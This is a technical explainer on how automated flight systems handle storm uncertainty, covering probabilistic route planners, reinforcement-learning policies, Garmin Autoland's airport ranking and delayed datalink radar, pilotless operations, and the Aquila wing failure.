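Suppose an aircraft is in clear air two steps before the deadline. If it goes straight, it has a 20 percent chance of entering a storm at the next step, and otherwise it is certain to reach the waypoint on time. If it turns left, the storm risk is only 5 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that wind will make it late. The chance of success is 0.80 going straight and 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 turning left, so the planner turns left. If the deadline were too early for the left-hand route, that route would have no chance of success, and the planner would go straight despite the 20 percent storm risk.

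The result is a policy, a table that gives an action for every position, heading and time. If wind pushes the aircraft off its path, the table already contains the best action from the new position.

### Two simulated flights

Hentzen and colleagues tested the planner on two flights, one of 340 km and one of 455 km, using the storms of 19 December 2016. They simulated each flight 10,000 times with random disturbances and checked the simulated flights against the storms radar had observed.

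| Flight | Deadline | Average flight time | Predicted chance of success | Simulated flights that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First, coarse grid | 40 min | 30.4 min | 100% | 100% |
| First, fine grid | 40 min | 29.6 min | 100% | 100% |
| Second, fine grid | 40 min | 38 min | 56% | 88% |
| Second, fine grid | 60 min | 39 min | 100% | 95% |

On the first flight, the aircraft flew straight and then passed through a gap between two groups of storms. The fine grid marked less of the airspace as dangerous, so the aircraft could pass closer to the storms and arrive sooner.

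The second flight had only about five minutes to spare before the 40-minute deadline, too little to go around the storms. The planner gave zero value to both arriving late and flying into a storm, so it sent the aircraft through areas where storms were likely, though none appeared there. With a 60-minute deadline, the planner could take the aircraft north of the storms, and the average flight lasted only a minute longer.

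The researchers regard the difference between 56 and 88 percent as harmless, because the planner was too cautious. This may be partly because it multiplies the chances of avoiding a storm at each step. If an aircraft spends five steps in an area with a 10 percent storm probability, the planner calculates a 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, chance of staying clear. But the steps are only two minutes apart, so the same storm would probably affect all of them. If the storm is either present for all five steps or absent for all five, the true chance is 90 percent.

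The last row of the table is more worrying because the planner predicted near-certain success, yet about one flight in twenty failed. The paper doesn't report whether those flights were late or entered a storm. The researchers also had too little data to properly measure the errors in the part of the nowcast that the 60-minute plan relied on.

### New cells, shared errors and slow computers

The planner can allow for a new cell only if it forms close to existing ones, because the map shows a probability of zero far from any storm, however unstable the air is. The map is also two-dimensional. When the cloud that SQ321 met was still far below the aircraft's path, such a map would have either marked it as an obstacle at every altitude or left it out.

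The planner also does not account for errors that several cells share, because it draws each cell's error separately. If a forecaster misjudges the wind that carries the storms, all of them will be out of place in the same direction. Hentzen and colleagues argue that treating groups as independent is safe, because it can only overstate the chance that at least one of them covers a given point. That is true if the groups tend to cover the point together.

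Assuming that forecast errors are independent is less safe when an aircraft may need a second way out. Suppose two gaps in a line of storms each have an 80 percent chance of staying open. If their forecast errors are independent, the chance that at least one stays open is 96 percent. If the gaps always stay open or close together, because the growth of the whole line determines both, the chance is only 80 percent. In *Optimal Aircraft Trajectory Planning in the Presence of Stochastic Convective Weather Cells*, González-Arribas, Hentzen and colleagues (2017) called such correlations the main difficulty in planning around several storms, but their own test included only one storm.

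The planner was too slow to use in flight. On an ordinary processor, the coarse grid took about 25 minutes, during which the aircraft would have flown 325 km, nearly the whole first flight. The fine grid took four and a half hours. The coarse grid has 29,568 combinations of position and heading, and halving its spacing in both directions makes four times as many. Including ten altitudes would multiply the number by ten.

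A slow planner also can't use new observations. The policy responds to the aircraft's position, but the storm probabilities stay as they were when the calculation began. It therefore can't represent a plan pilots use all the time, which is to fly towards a gap, look again from closer up, and turn back if it has closed. Hentzen and colleagues suggest recalculating the route with each new nowcast once computers are fast enough.

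### Keeping a fixed distance

The simplest alternative is to keep a fixed distance from every storm, such as the FAA's 20 miles (32 km). This rule needs no probabilities, and anyone can check whether an aircraft is following it. But forecast errors grow with lead time, so one distance can't suit every case.

Under the logistic formula, if σ is 5 km, a margin of 13 km keeps the chance that a storm drifts across it to 1 percent. If σ is 10 km, as it might be for a longer forecast, a 1 percent chance requires 25 km. Cutting the chance to 0.1 percent at that σ requires 38 km, more than the FAA's distance. These figures leave out storm growth, which would increase all of them.

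Hentzen and colleagues point out that when there are many storms, a planner with margins wide enough to guard against every possible error may find no route at all. It then can't help choose the least dangerous one.

*A Multi-Aircraft Co-Operative Trajectory Planning Model Under Dynamic Thunderstorm Cells* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a planner at three fixed avoidance distances, with 100 simulations for each. Each simulation had four aircraft and one storm moving on a predictable track.

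| Avoidance distance | Storm violations | Path length compared with planned route | Computing time per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 nautical miles | 1% | 1.13 times | 3.4 s |
| 30 nautical miles | 1% | 1.16 times | 5.0 s |
| 40 nautical miles | 1% | 1.26 times | 8.3 s |

Doubling the distance doubled the extra flying, from 13 to 26 percent, without reducing the number of aircraft that came too close to the storm. The storm was predictable, so the wider distance had little to protect against. One violation in 100 runs is also too few to show a difference between the three.

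### Planning against many forecasts

Another approach is to plan against all the members of an ensemble forecast at once. *Stochastic Flight Plan Optimization* (2023) chooses the flight plan with the best average result across the members, and notes that most commercial flight-planning software still relies on a single forecast. Averaging works well for fuel, because a headwind on one flight and a tailwind on another cancel out, but it works badly for storms. A route that saves ten minutes in 19 members and crosses a severe storm in the twentieth may have the best average, depending on the time penalty the planner assigns to the storm.

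González-Arribas and colleagues made that choice explicit. Their second planner minimises

flight time + w × exposure,

where exposure is the storm probability added up over every second of the flight. If w is 20, ten seconds at a probability of 0.3 count as much as an extra minute of flying. The planner used 20 random versions of the storm and took about 40 seconds. Its route was 13 seconds shorter than the reach-avoid route, which took about 700 seconds to compute even on a coarse grid.

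The other option is to limit the probability of entering a storm and find the shortest route within that limit. *Informed scenario-based RRT\* for aircraft trajectory planning under ensemble forecasting of thunderstorms* (Andrés, González-Arribas and colleagues, 2021) used a limit of 10 percent and an ensemble of 20 forecasts, so a route could cross storms in at most two of them.

Their software picks random points on the map and connects them into a tree of possible routes that starts at the aircraft. It counts the storms each branch has crossed in any member and rejects a branch if the count goes above two. Once a branch reaches the destination, the software searches for shorter routes only within an ellipse around the best one so far. A graphics processor checks all the storms at once, which cut the time per check from 2.85 seconds to about a thousandth of a second. The software usually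 found a nearly optimal route in about ten seconds.

The test route was about 590 km long, over the Atlantic north-west of the Canary Islands. The direct path crossed storms in every member of the forecast ensemble. After a longer search of about 80 seconds, the planner found routes 1.3 to 2.0 percent longer than the direct path, which adds less than a minute of flight time.

The ensemble in this test was artificial, because weather models in 2021 could not predict individual storms well enough. To create each member of the ensemble, Andrés and colleagues took a map of storm probabilities, divided into squares about 10 km wide, and decided at random whether each square contained a storm. A real storm 50 km wide is either present or absent as a whole, so neighbouring squares should usually match. Drawing each square separately instead puts pieces of storm in the same areas in nearly every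 member. This makes the members too similar, which may be why allowing more than two crossings hardly shortened the route.

Real storm ensembles now exist, such as StormScope's set of 16 forecasts. But 16 or 20 forecasts are too few to enforce a strict limit on risk. With 20 forecasts, the smallest nonzero risk the planner can estimate is one in 20, or 5 percent, so a limit of 1 percent rules out any route that crosses a storm in even one forecast. A route that crosses no storm in any of them could still have a true risk well above 1 percent.

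### Policies learned in simulation

Reinforcement learning replaces calculation during the flight with training beforehand. Over thousands of simulated flights, a neural network receives points for good results and penalties for bad ones, and gradually learns which actions score best. The trained network chooses a heading in less than 20 milliseconds, according to Pang and colleagues. The planner with fixed distances took 41 seconds for eight aircraft.

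The results depended heavily on how predictable the storms were. When the storms followed known tracks, an aircraft came too close to a storm in up to 5 percent of runs. When the storms moved at random, this happened in 5 percent of runs with one small storm, 10 percent with one large storm and 34 percent with three large storms. The paper's summary gives 4 percent for random tracks, but this matches the highest rate of conflicts between aircraft, not between aircraft and storms.

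*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with MAF-Net for Safe Trajectory Planning* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a filter to the same kind of network. The filter divides the compass into 12 sectors, checks each for storms and other aircraft within 30 nautical miles, and replaces an unsafe heading with the nearest safe one. In runs with eight aircraft, the filter reduced the share with storm violations from 5 percent to 1 percent.

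The researchers also tested the effect of errors in the aircraft's position by adding a random error to the distance flown in each 12-second step. Storm violations rose to 3 percent when the error's standard deviation was half that distance, or about 0.7 nautical miles, and to 17.5 percent when the standard deviation was doubled. Only the aircraft's position was uncertain, because the software was always given the storms' exact tracks. Pang and colleagues name uncertain storm forecasts as an important next step. Until someone accounts for them, the 1 percent figure is little guide to performance in real storms. The filter would also not have helped SQ321, because it would have counted a sector with no radar echo as safe.

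The points system can contain an unstated decision about how much risk to accept. In the 2026 version, the software lost 8 points for a storm violation and gained 10 for reaching the waypoint, so a flight that broke the storm limit for one step and then arrived could still gain points overall. The developers also set a 1 percent limit on violations during training, but that limit applies to the average over many simulated flights, so an operator can't use it to judge how dangerous the next flight will be.

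Other work is at an earlier stage. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning and Search for Flight Trajectory Planning* (2025) treats all weather data as exact and leaves uncertainty to later research. In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the potential of Deep-Q Networks for weather avoidance in aviation*, Posker (2025) trained software that avoided all bad weather in most runs but sometimes flew unrealistic paths. Posker found no case of a reinforcement-learning system entering service to direct air traffic.

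### A gap that may close

Minimizing the average delay and keeping within a safety limit can lead to opposite decisions. In a hypothetical case, an aircraft is approaching a gap between two storms, and the gap has a 20 percent chance of closing before the aircraft arrives. Going around the storms adds 12 minutes. Trying the gap, finding it closed and turning back adds 30 minutes.

Trying the gap adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average, compared with 12 minutes for the detour. It remains faster on average as long as the chance of the gap closing is below 12 ÷ 30, or 40 percent.

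This assumes that the aircraft always notices when the gap has closed. Suppose its sensor misses a closed gap 5 percent of the time. The chance of flying into the storm is then

0.2 × 0.05 = 1 percent.

If the operator's limit is one storm entry in 1,000 attempts, the aircraft must take the detour, even though flying through the gap is faster on average. The gap route would meet the limit if the sensor missed no more than 0.5 percent of closed gaps, or if a second, independent sensor caught nine out of ten of the first one's misses.

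A fleet that faced this choice 1,000 times and always tried the gap would turn back 190 times and enter a storm 10 times. It would save 6,300 minutes, or 105 hours, compared with always taking the detour. A planner that minimised average delay, counting each storm entry as a set number of minutes, would try the gap unless that number was more than 630. Someone has to choose the number, and most operators would probably find it easier to defend a limit on the chance of entering a storm.

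### Alternates, extra fuel and pathfinder flights

Airlines deal with the same uncertainty mainly by planning flights so that they can still land safely if the forecast is wrong. Under US rules, a domestic airline flight must have an alternate airport unless the forecast for the destination shows a cloud base at least 2,000 feet above the airport and visibility of at least 3 miles from an hour before arrival to an hour after. The aircraft must carry enough fuel to reach the destination, continue to the most distant alternate in its plan, and then cruise for another 45 minutes. The dispatcher must also allow for forecast weather and likely delays, and can add fuel for a detour or to wait for a storm to pass.

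Following these rules doesn't require knowing the probability that a particular gap will close. The rules preserve the option of turning back, which the reach-avoid planner lacked on its second flight. If a safe diversion were worth 0.9 instead of zero, the planner would choose it over a route with a 20 percent chance of entering a storm, which is worth 0.8.

Carrying extra fuel as protection against storms makes an aircraft heavier, so it burns more fuel. If an airliner burns 3 percent of the weight of its extra fuel each hour to carry it, carrying an extra tonne for five hours uses about 150 kg. This happens on every flight that carries the extra fuel, including those that meet no storm.

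When a storm has closed a departure route near an airport, controllers sometimes ask one crew to try it as a "pathfinder". If the flight gets through, they can reopen the route to the other waiting aircraft. In the gap example, a successful attempt would save 12 minutes for each aircraft that followed, but the first crew would bear all of the risk.

An attempt can also fail. On 31 July 2024, a Delta flight tried to reopen a departure route from the New York area, met storms and had to leave by another route, according to Choi, Idris and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Decision-Making and Optimal Utilization of Pathfinding Flights during Convective Weather*. Crews may decline such a request. Choi and colleagues model the process with three probabilities: that the weather looks good enough to try (g), that a crew accepts (a), and that the attempt succeeds (s). In the long run, their equations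 imply that the route is open for a share of the time equal to

k ÷ (1 + g + g/a + k), where k = gs ÷ (1 − g).

If g and s are both 0.8, the route is open 48 percent of the time when half the crews accept and 55 percent when all of them do. An automated aircraft with a strict limit on storm risk would probably have to refuse, so a fleet of them would depend on other operators' crews to find out when a route was usable again.

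### Checking the probabilities

A planner is safe only if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as predicted. If half of the gaps in the example closed, instead of the predicted fifth, trying one would add an average of 15 minutes to the flight, more than the detour would. The chance of entering a storm would be 2.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

Forecasts of common events are fairly easy to check. Ground radar shows whether a gap between storms closed even if no aircraft flew there, whereas turbulence goes unmeasured when pilots avoid it. If a calibrated planner gives each of 400 gaps a 20 percent chance of closing, between about 16 and 24 percent of them should close.

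Showing that storm entries are rare takes many flights. If none of n independent flights enters a storm, the operator can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. So 100 simulated flights with no storm entry are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 flights with no storm entry.

Those flights also have to meet different storms. Hentzen and colleagues simulated 10,000 flights for each case, but all of them faced the same storms on the same morning. That is a large sample of the aircraft's random movements but a sample of one for the storm forecast. They measured the forecast errors using nowcasts from five days in December, including the day of the simulated flights. Those five days cannot show how wrong the forecasts are in summer.

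An operator with too few cases to measure the whole risk directly can measure each part separately. In the gap example, it could measure how often gaps close and how often the sensor misses a closed one, then multiply the two rates. But this works only if the sensor is equally good in every kind of storm. Gaps often close because a new cell grows in them, and a young cell may contain too little rain for radar to detect. If the sensor missed a quarter of such cells, the risk in those gaps would be 5 percent, five times the calculated figure.

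Choosing the route that looks safest also makes its risk look smaller than it is. Suppose ten routes each have a true risk of 5 percent, and the planner tests them against a 20-member ensemble. Each route has a 36 percent chance of avoiding storms in all 20 members. If the routes' results are independent, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one route looks perfectly safe, and the planner will pick it. Testing the chosen route against new ensemble members would reveal this kind of luck, but not an error that all the members share, such as a type of storm that the weather model never produces.

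## Garmin Autoland and automatic flight with delayed weather data

Hentzen, Pang and their colleagues tested their route planners only in simulation, but Garmin Autoland already flies in certified aircraft. If the pilot of a small plane collapses, Autoland chooses an airport, steers around bad weather and lands. Its storm data comes from datalink weather, which can be many minutes old. Relying on old data is a reasonable risk when nobody on board can fly, but it would be far too risky on everyday flights, where the system would also have to make the weather decisions that a pilot now makes before takeoff.

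### What starts Autoland

Garmin, a US maker of aircraft electronics, began developing Autoland in 2011. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three aircraft types that gained approval in 2020: the Piper M600 and Daher TBM 940, both single-engine turboprops, and the Cirrus Vision Jet. By April 2026, the list also included the HondaJet and several King Air twin turboprops, according to *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA).

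A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start by itself in three situations:

- The aircraft has flown erratically, the autopilot has levelled it, and the pilot still does not respond.
- The pilot has not touched the controls or displays for a set time and does not answer a message on the screen.
- The cabin has lost pressure, and the pilot has not taken over after an automatic emergency descent.

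In that descent, the aircraft normally turns 90 degrees left and goes down to 15,000 feet, according to the UK CAA's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from Britain's aviation regulator. The manufacturer sets the direction of the turn in advance, so the turn could take the aircraft towards a storm.

People on board have up to 10 seconds to cancel Autoland after someone presses the button, or up to two minutes if it starts automatically. Autoland then broadcasts a distress message and flies straight for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic. A pilot who recovers can take back control at any time by disconnecting the autopilot.

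Autoland can also start when nobody needs it. In September 2024 an unidentified object struck a Vision Jet that was approaching Austin, Texas. The pilot said the impact triggered Autoland. The aircraft's computer recorded two activations of 10 seconds each, and the pilot landed the aircraft.

### How it ranks airports

Autoland searches for airports within 200 nautical miles, or within range of the aircraft's remaining fuel if that is shorter. It selects only from airports with a published satellite-navigation approach and gives priority to those with a control tower. On a King Air, it looks for a hard runway at least 4,000 feet long, according to Twin & Turbine (2023), a magazine for pilots of such aircraft. According to an earlier article in the magazine, Autoland ranks the options in 0.8 seconds or less.

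Haskins, Duerksen and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency autoland system*, a patent granted to Garmin, describe one way to do the ranking, though the certified product may differ. The software gives each runway a merit M between −1 and 1 for each of several attributes, such as length, weather and travel time. A negative merit means that the attribute is outside its limit. Each attribute also has a weight K, and the total is

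total = Σ(K × M) − penalty.

The penalty is zero if every attribute is within its limit. Otherwise it equals the sum of all the weights, which is the highest score any runway could reach. Here are three hypothetical airports:

| Airport | Runway (weight 3) | Weather (weight 4) | Travel time (weight 3) | Weighted sum | Penalty | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Near, beside a storm | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 10 | −5.1 |
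| Farther away, clear | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Far away, short runway | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |

The software chooses the clear airport. It would choose even the far airport with the short runway over the one beside the storm, because the penalty always ranks a runway with any attribute outside its limit below every runway with none. But if the airport beside the storm were the only one in range, the software would choose it. The aircraft has to land somewhere, so the limits can only rank the options.

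### Which weather it avoids

The patent describes using airports' weather reports and forecasts to determine conditions there. According to *Hands off*, an article by the US aircraft owners and pilots association AOPA, radar images of storms along the route reach the aircraft through ADS-B, a radio link from ground stations, or through SiriusXM satellite radio. The UK CAA notes that Autoland can avoid weather only "if suitable data is received by datalink". Without such data, it could still find an airport and land, but it would have no information about storms along the route.

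Haskins and colleagues describe several rules for keeping away from the most intense echoes, which the radar picture shows in red:

- A runway loses points if the route to it passes within roughly 5 to 15 miles of a red area.
- It gets a negative merit if the route passes within roughly 2 to 4 miles. The software may increase this distance for a large storm.
- Where the echo strengthens from low to medium within about a mile, the software treats the area as if it were red.
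- If these rules leave no route at all, the software relaxes them until it finds one.

The FAA advises pilots to stay at least 20 miles from intense radar echoes, so the system described in the patent would let an aircraft pass much closer than a careful pilot should. But a detour delays care for someone who needs a doctor, so Autoland has to balance that delay against the danger of the storm.

The system also estimates whether a storm will move onto the route or the runway. If precipitation at the chosen airport exceeds the allowed level, the system picks another airport, according to *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article for the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA.

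Neither the FAA's overview nor the UK CAA's notice gives a maximum wind, a minimum distance from storms or an icing limit. According to AOPA, each aircraft's manufacturer can set the runway and weather criteria. On AOPA's demonstration flight in a Piper M600, Autoland landed in a 10-knot crosswind, slightly left of the runway's centre. Autoland has no minimum cloud height or visibility because it doesn't rely on a view outside the aircraft.

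Autoland can switch on ice protection when the temperature is near freezing, though the UK CAA says this depends on the type of aircraft. Ice protection works only in the conditions it was designed for, as the crash of American Eagle flight 4184 showed. Autoland also receives no reports of how slippery a runway is, so it may choose an icy one.

Autoland has two other limitations that matter if the weather changes late in the flight. It has no missed approach procedure, the standard manoeuvre in which a pilot gives up a landing and climbs away, and it does not follow instructions from controllers. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020) warns controllers that their calls may go unanswered. A controller who sees a new storm on the route can tell a passenger about it, but neither can give Autoland a new heading.

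### When a radar picture is older than its label

A datalink radar picture combines images from many ground radars. Each radar takes minutes to scan the sky, and the provider must then collect the images, merge them and send out the result. The cockpit display counts the picture's age only from the time of merging. If a radar finishes scanning a storm at 12:00, the provider merges the images at 12:07, and the aircraft receives the picture at 12:08, the display shows an age of one minute even though the storm data are eight minutes old.

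The NTSB has warned pilots about delayed weather data after two fatal accidents. ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots on limitations of in-cockpit weather radar* reports that in both accidents, the display showed the radar image as one minute old when the data were up to five to eight minutes old. In one accident, a private pilot with four passengers flew into a developing rain shower and the aircraft broke up, killing all five. AOPA reports that the last three images the pilot received were six, seven and almost eight minutes old.

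In the worst cases the FAA describes, the data are 15 to 20 minutes older than the label. In 15 minutes, a storm moving at 40 knots travels

40 × 15 ÷ 60 = 10 nautical miles.

An error of that size can reverse the choice of airport. Suppose the picture shows the storm 15 nautical miles from a runway and moving towards it at 40 knots, apparently 22.5 minutes away. An aircraft 40 nautical miles from the runway, flying at 200 knots, will land in 12 minutes, apparently with more than 10 minutes to spare. But if the storm is really only 5 nautical miles from the runway, it will arrive in 7.5 minutes, 4.5 minutes before the aircraft.

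Software can correct for much of this error by projecting the storm's position forward, as the patent proposes. If its estimate of the storm's speed is within 10 knots, the error after 15 minutes falls from 10 nautical miles to 2.5. But the software also needs the true age of the data. If it treats eight-minute-old data as one minute old, it leaves out seven minutes of movement, or 4.7 nautical miles. That is more than the 2 to 4 miles at which the patent gives a route a negative merit, so a route that appears clear of the storm could cross it. Neither regulator explains whether the certified system allows for the hidden delay. Cirrus's *Vision Jet* page advertises "real-time data including weather updates", which is misleading for a radar mosaic.

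No correction can account for a cell that formed or grew rapidly upward after the radar scan, as the cloud that SQ321 met could have done. Some of the older cells in the radar image will have died out since the scan, so the software may detour around clear air.

Datalink weather is still good enough to choose an airport on the clear side of a line of storms. Onboard radar would add current data about the air ahead, though SQ321's crew had radar and its display was empty.

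### The first emergency landing

Autoland was first used outside testing and demonstrations on 20 December 2025, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The aircraft, a King Air built in 1984, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. King Air Magazine reports that a workshop had added Autoland to it in February 2025.

The aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet, according to a statement by its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, quoted in Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*. The company's chief executive said Autoland started by itself when cabin pressure fell below the safe level, according to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports that the FAA said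 the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

Autoland transmitted radio messages reporting an incapacitated pilot, but both pilots were conscious. According to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, the operator said the pilots had chosen to leave the system in control, which it called a "conservative judgment". The broadcast's wording is a design limitation, because the system sends its standard message about an incapacitated pilot whatever the reason for the activation.

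The flight shows that Autoland can complete a real emergency landing. It is weaker evidence for flying without a pilot, because two pilots were there to take over if anything went wrong. One success is also almost no evidence of how often the system would choose a dangerous route around storms.

### Why emergency approval is not enough for routine flights

A failure rate that is very good for an emergency system can be far too high for routine use. Suppose pilots become incapacitated on one flight in a million, every such flight would otherwise crash, and Autoland fails one time in 100. Over 100 million flights, there would be 100 emergencies, and Autoland would reduce crashes from 100 to one. If it landed the aircraft on all 100 million flights, it would cause a million crashes.

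The real failure rate may be much lower, but showing that takes a lot of evidence. AOPA reported in 2020 that Garmin had made about 800 automatic landings. Even 800 landings without a failure would show only that the rate was probably below 3 in 800, or about 0.4 percent, which is easily good enough for a last resort.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* sets a much stricter standard for airliners that routinely land themselves in fog. The chance of touching down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway must be no more than one in a million. The same limit applies to touching down more than 2,700 feet along it, or with a wheel more than 70 feet from the centreline. Manufacturers have to include headwinds, crosswinds, turbulence and wind shear in the calculation, in the proportions expected in service. Showing such a rate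 by test flights alone would take about three million landings without a failure, so manufacturers rely heavily on simulation.

Airliner automatic landing systems use precise radio signals from the ground, two or three autopilots, and specially trained crews. The pilot must be able to disconnect the system and either land by hand or climb away. In Europe, EASA requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. Garmin Autoland does not have to meet these conditions, and Franklin states that regulators have not approved it for normal flight.

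These standards cover the approach and landing. They do not set a maximum probability of flying into a storm on the way, and an aircraft that avoids weather by itself would need such a limit. Manufacturers can simulate millions of landings because they have good statistical models of wind near a runway. Simulating storm avoidance in the same way would require equally good models of how storms grow and of the errors in the radar picture.

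Autoland also benefits from decisions a pilot has already made. Pilots seldom collapse because of the weather, so most emergencies will begin on flights that a healthy pilot judged safe to start, with enough fuel and a route clear of the worst storms. Autoland then flies for perhaps an hour, while controllers keep other aircraft out of its way. An aircraft with no pilot would have to decide whether to take off, and over thousands of hours would meet every kind of weather on its routes.

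It would also have to avoid other traffic. The FAA and the UK CAA state that Autoland does not respond to onboard collision warnings, although IFATCA claims in a paper that it can. Aerospace America, an aerospace engineering magazine, lists detecting and avoiding other aircraft among the breakthroughs that fully automated private flying still requires. The analyst Richard Aboulafia nevertheless told the magazine that Autoland "could be a back door to standard automated flying". That is plausible for the landing itself, since each use adds evidence, but emergencies are too rare to provide much evidence about how Autoland handles storms.

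### Who would decide without a pilot on board

Several companies want to make such flights routine. Reliable Robotics is automating existing aircraft so that a pilot on the ground can fly them, with an autopilot that stays on throughout the flight. The FAA accepted the company's certification plan in June 2023 (AIN, *Reliable Robotics Autopilot Tech Earns FAA Nod*, 2024). In February 2024 it took a further step towards approval by accepting the technical requirements for the company's navigation and autopilot systems (Reed, *FAA Accepts Technical Requirements For Reliable Robotics' Navigation and Autopilot Systems*, 2024). Such requirements ensure that an aircraft follows its route accurately, but someone still has to choose a route clear of storms.

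Wisk, owned by Boeing, is developing an air taxi that would carry passengers with no pilot on board and a supervisor on the ground. Merlin is developing software to fly existing aircraft, at first with a pilot still in the cockpit. Of the three companies, only Merlin would have a pilot who could check the radar against the view outside.

The work could be divided by how old the information is. A dispatcher can use forecasts to cancel a flight, add fuel or choose an alternate airport hours ahead. A remote supervisor can use ground radar to reroute the aircraft away from a line of storms. In the last few minutes before it reaches the weather, the aircraft has to react to its own sensors, because asking a person takes too long. Radar data might already be six minutes old when the supervisor sees them. If the supervisor then takes two minutes to notice the problem and choose a detour, and a controller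 takes one more to approve it, a storm moving at 40 knots will have travelled 6 nautical miles since the scan.

If the link fails, the weather picture on board stops updating. A system like Autoland could then serve as the fallback, and Haskins and colleagues suggest that ground staff could also activate it remotely to bring an uncrewed aircraft back to base. The safest choice would be an airport well clear of every storm in the last picture, even if a closer airport still looked open.

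European researchers are testing how people on the ground would work with an airliner that has lost its only pilot. Controllers took part in simulations in late 2025 for SOLO, a project led by Airbus. IFATCA reports that controllers in one set of trials would not support such flights unless the airline had an assistant on the ground who knew the aircraft's condition and plans. They also worried that messages between the assistant and the control centre would take too long and contain errors.

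In the simulations, an aircraft at cruising altitude kept to an agreed path for seven minutes after the announcement that its pilot was incapacitated. This makes it predictable for controllers, but an airliner covers about 56 miles in that time. If a fast-growing storm like the one SQ321 met lay ahead, the aircraft could not both avoid it and stay where controllers expected.

IFATCA noted that ICAO had no standards for automatic emergency systems in April 2026, so each manufacturer could decide how its own system would behave.

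## Three uncrewed aircraft lost in flight

An uncrewed aircraft can be far lighter and slower than an airliner, but then ordinary wind can destroy it. Facebook's solar-powered Aquila broke a wing while landing in Arizona in 2016, and Airbus's solar-powered Zephyr broke up while climbing over Western Australia in 2019. Two Amazon MK30 delivery drones fell in Oregon in December 2024 because their software stopped the propellers in the air after a wrong altitude reading. None of these accidents hurt anyone. A better forecast might have saved Zephyr. It would probably have helped Aquila less, because the crew had already measured too much wind, and no forecast could have corrected the MK30's software.

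### Why a small gust upsets a slow aircraft

When rising air meets a wing, it changes the angle at which the air arrives. The change depends on the ratio of the two speeds:

change in angle = arctan(gust speed ÷ airspeed).

A gust from straight ahead raises the airspeed instead, and lift grows with the square of airspeed. The table shows both effects for a gust of 2 metres per second, about 4 knots.

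| Aircraft | Airspeed | Gust ÷ airspeed | Change in angle, gust from below | Extra lift, gust from ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airliner in cruise | 250 m/s | 0.8% | 0.5° | 2% |
| MK30 in cruise | 30 m/s | 7% | 3.8° | 14% |
| Aquila on approach | 12.3 m/s | 16% | 9.2° | 35% |

Many wings stall at an angle of attack of around 15 degrees, so a change of 9 degrees can use up most of the margin. Passengers on an airliner might not notice the same gust. A very light aircraft also has little inertia, so the gust soon carries it along. That relieves some of the load on the wing but pushes the aircraft off its path, and the autopilot has to bring it back.

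Slow aircraft also respond to smaller eddies. An airliner takes 0.4 to 4 seconds to cross the eddies that shake it. In that time, Aquila crossed only 5 to 50 metres. An eddy that small can roll an aircraft by lifting only one end of a long wing. No operational weather model comes close to representing eddies of this size. An eddy 50 metres across would be predictable for only about six minutes at an eddy dissipation rate of 0.1, by the turnover formula used for Lorenz's limit.

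### Aquila's landing in Arizona

Facebook designed Aquila to provide internet access from high altitude. Warwick's Aviation Week article, *NTSB*, gives its wingspan as 138 feet (42 metres) and its weight as 937 pounds (425 kg). The full-sized aircraft first flew on 28 June 2016 from Yuma Proving Ground, a military test site in the desert. The following account of the accident comes from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*.

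Aquila took off at 06:07. At 07:04 the crew on the ground tested its automatic landing system, the only normal way to land it, by flying a practice approach well above the ground. The system worked, but the crew noticed that the wind at the aircraft's altitude had risen above the test limit of 7 knots. They commanded the real landing 33 minutes later. By then the aircraft was measuring winds of 12 to 18 knots, and the wind at the surface reached 10 knots.

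The wing failed during the last seconds of the approach:

1. A gust lifted the aircraft above the planned descent path.
2. The autopilot lowered the nose to return to the path, and the airspeed rose from the normal 24 knots to 28.
3. As the aircraft came back down to the path, the autopilot began to raise the elevons, the hinged panels on the back of the wing that control pitch and roll.
4. The raised elevons, the extra speed and the wing's low angle to the air combined to push the outer wing down and twist it. At 20 feet above the ground, the outer part of the right wing bent downwards and broke.

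Aquila hit the ground four seconds later with its wings roughly level. Aerodynamic forces grow with the square of airspeed, so the increase from 24 to 28 knots raised them by a factor of (28 ÷ 24)², or 1.36, for the same angles to the airflow.

The autopilot had no good way to lose the extra speed. The motors were already near idle, and the inboard propellers were turning freely in the wind, the setting that produced the most drag. The NTSB named gusts "beyond the capabilities of the autopilot" as part of the probable cause and the shortage of drag as a contributing factor. Airbrakes could have let the aircraft descend more steeply without speeding up.

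A control rule that let Aquila stay above its planned descent path might also have helped. Its autopilot strained the wing by steering back to that path, as an altitude-hold mode can do by holding altitude in a storm. Staying high would have meant landing farther along, but the landing area was only 500 feet long, which the aircraft would cross in about 12 seconds.

The sky was clear and the temperature was already 33 °C. The NTSB classified the turbulence as moderate and convective, meaning that warm air rising from the ground caused it. Such air contains no rain for a weather radar to detect. Turbulence grades depend on the aircraft, so turbulence that was moderate for Aquila might have been light or negligible for an airliner.

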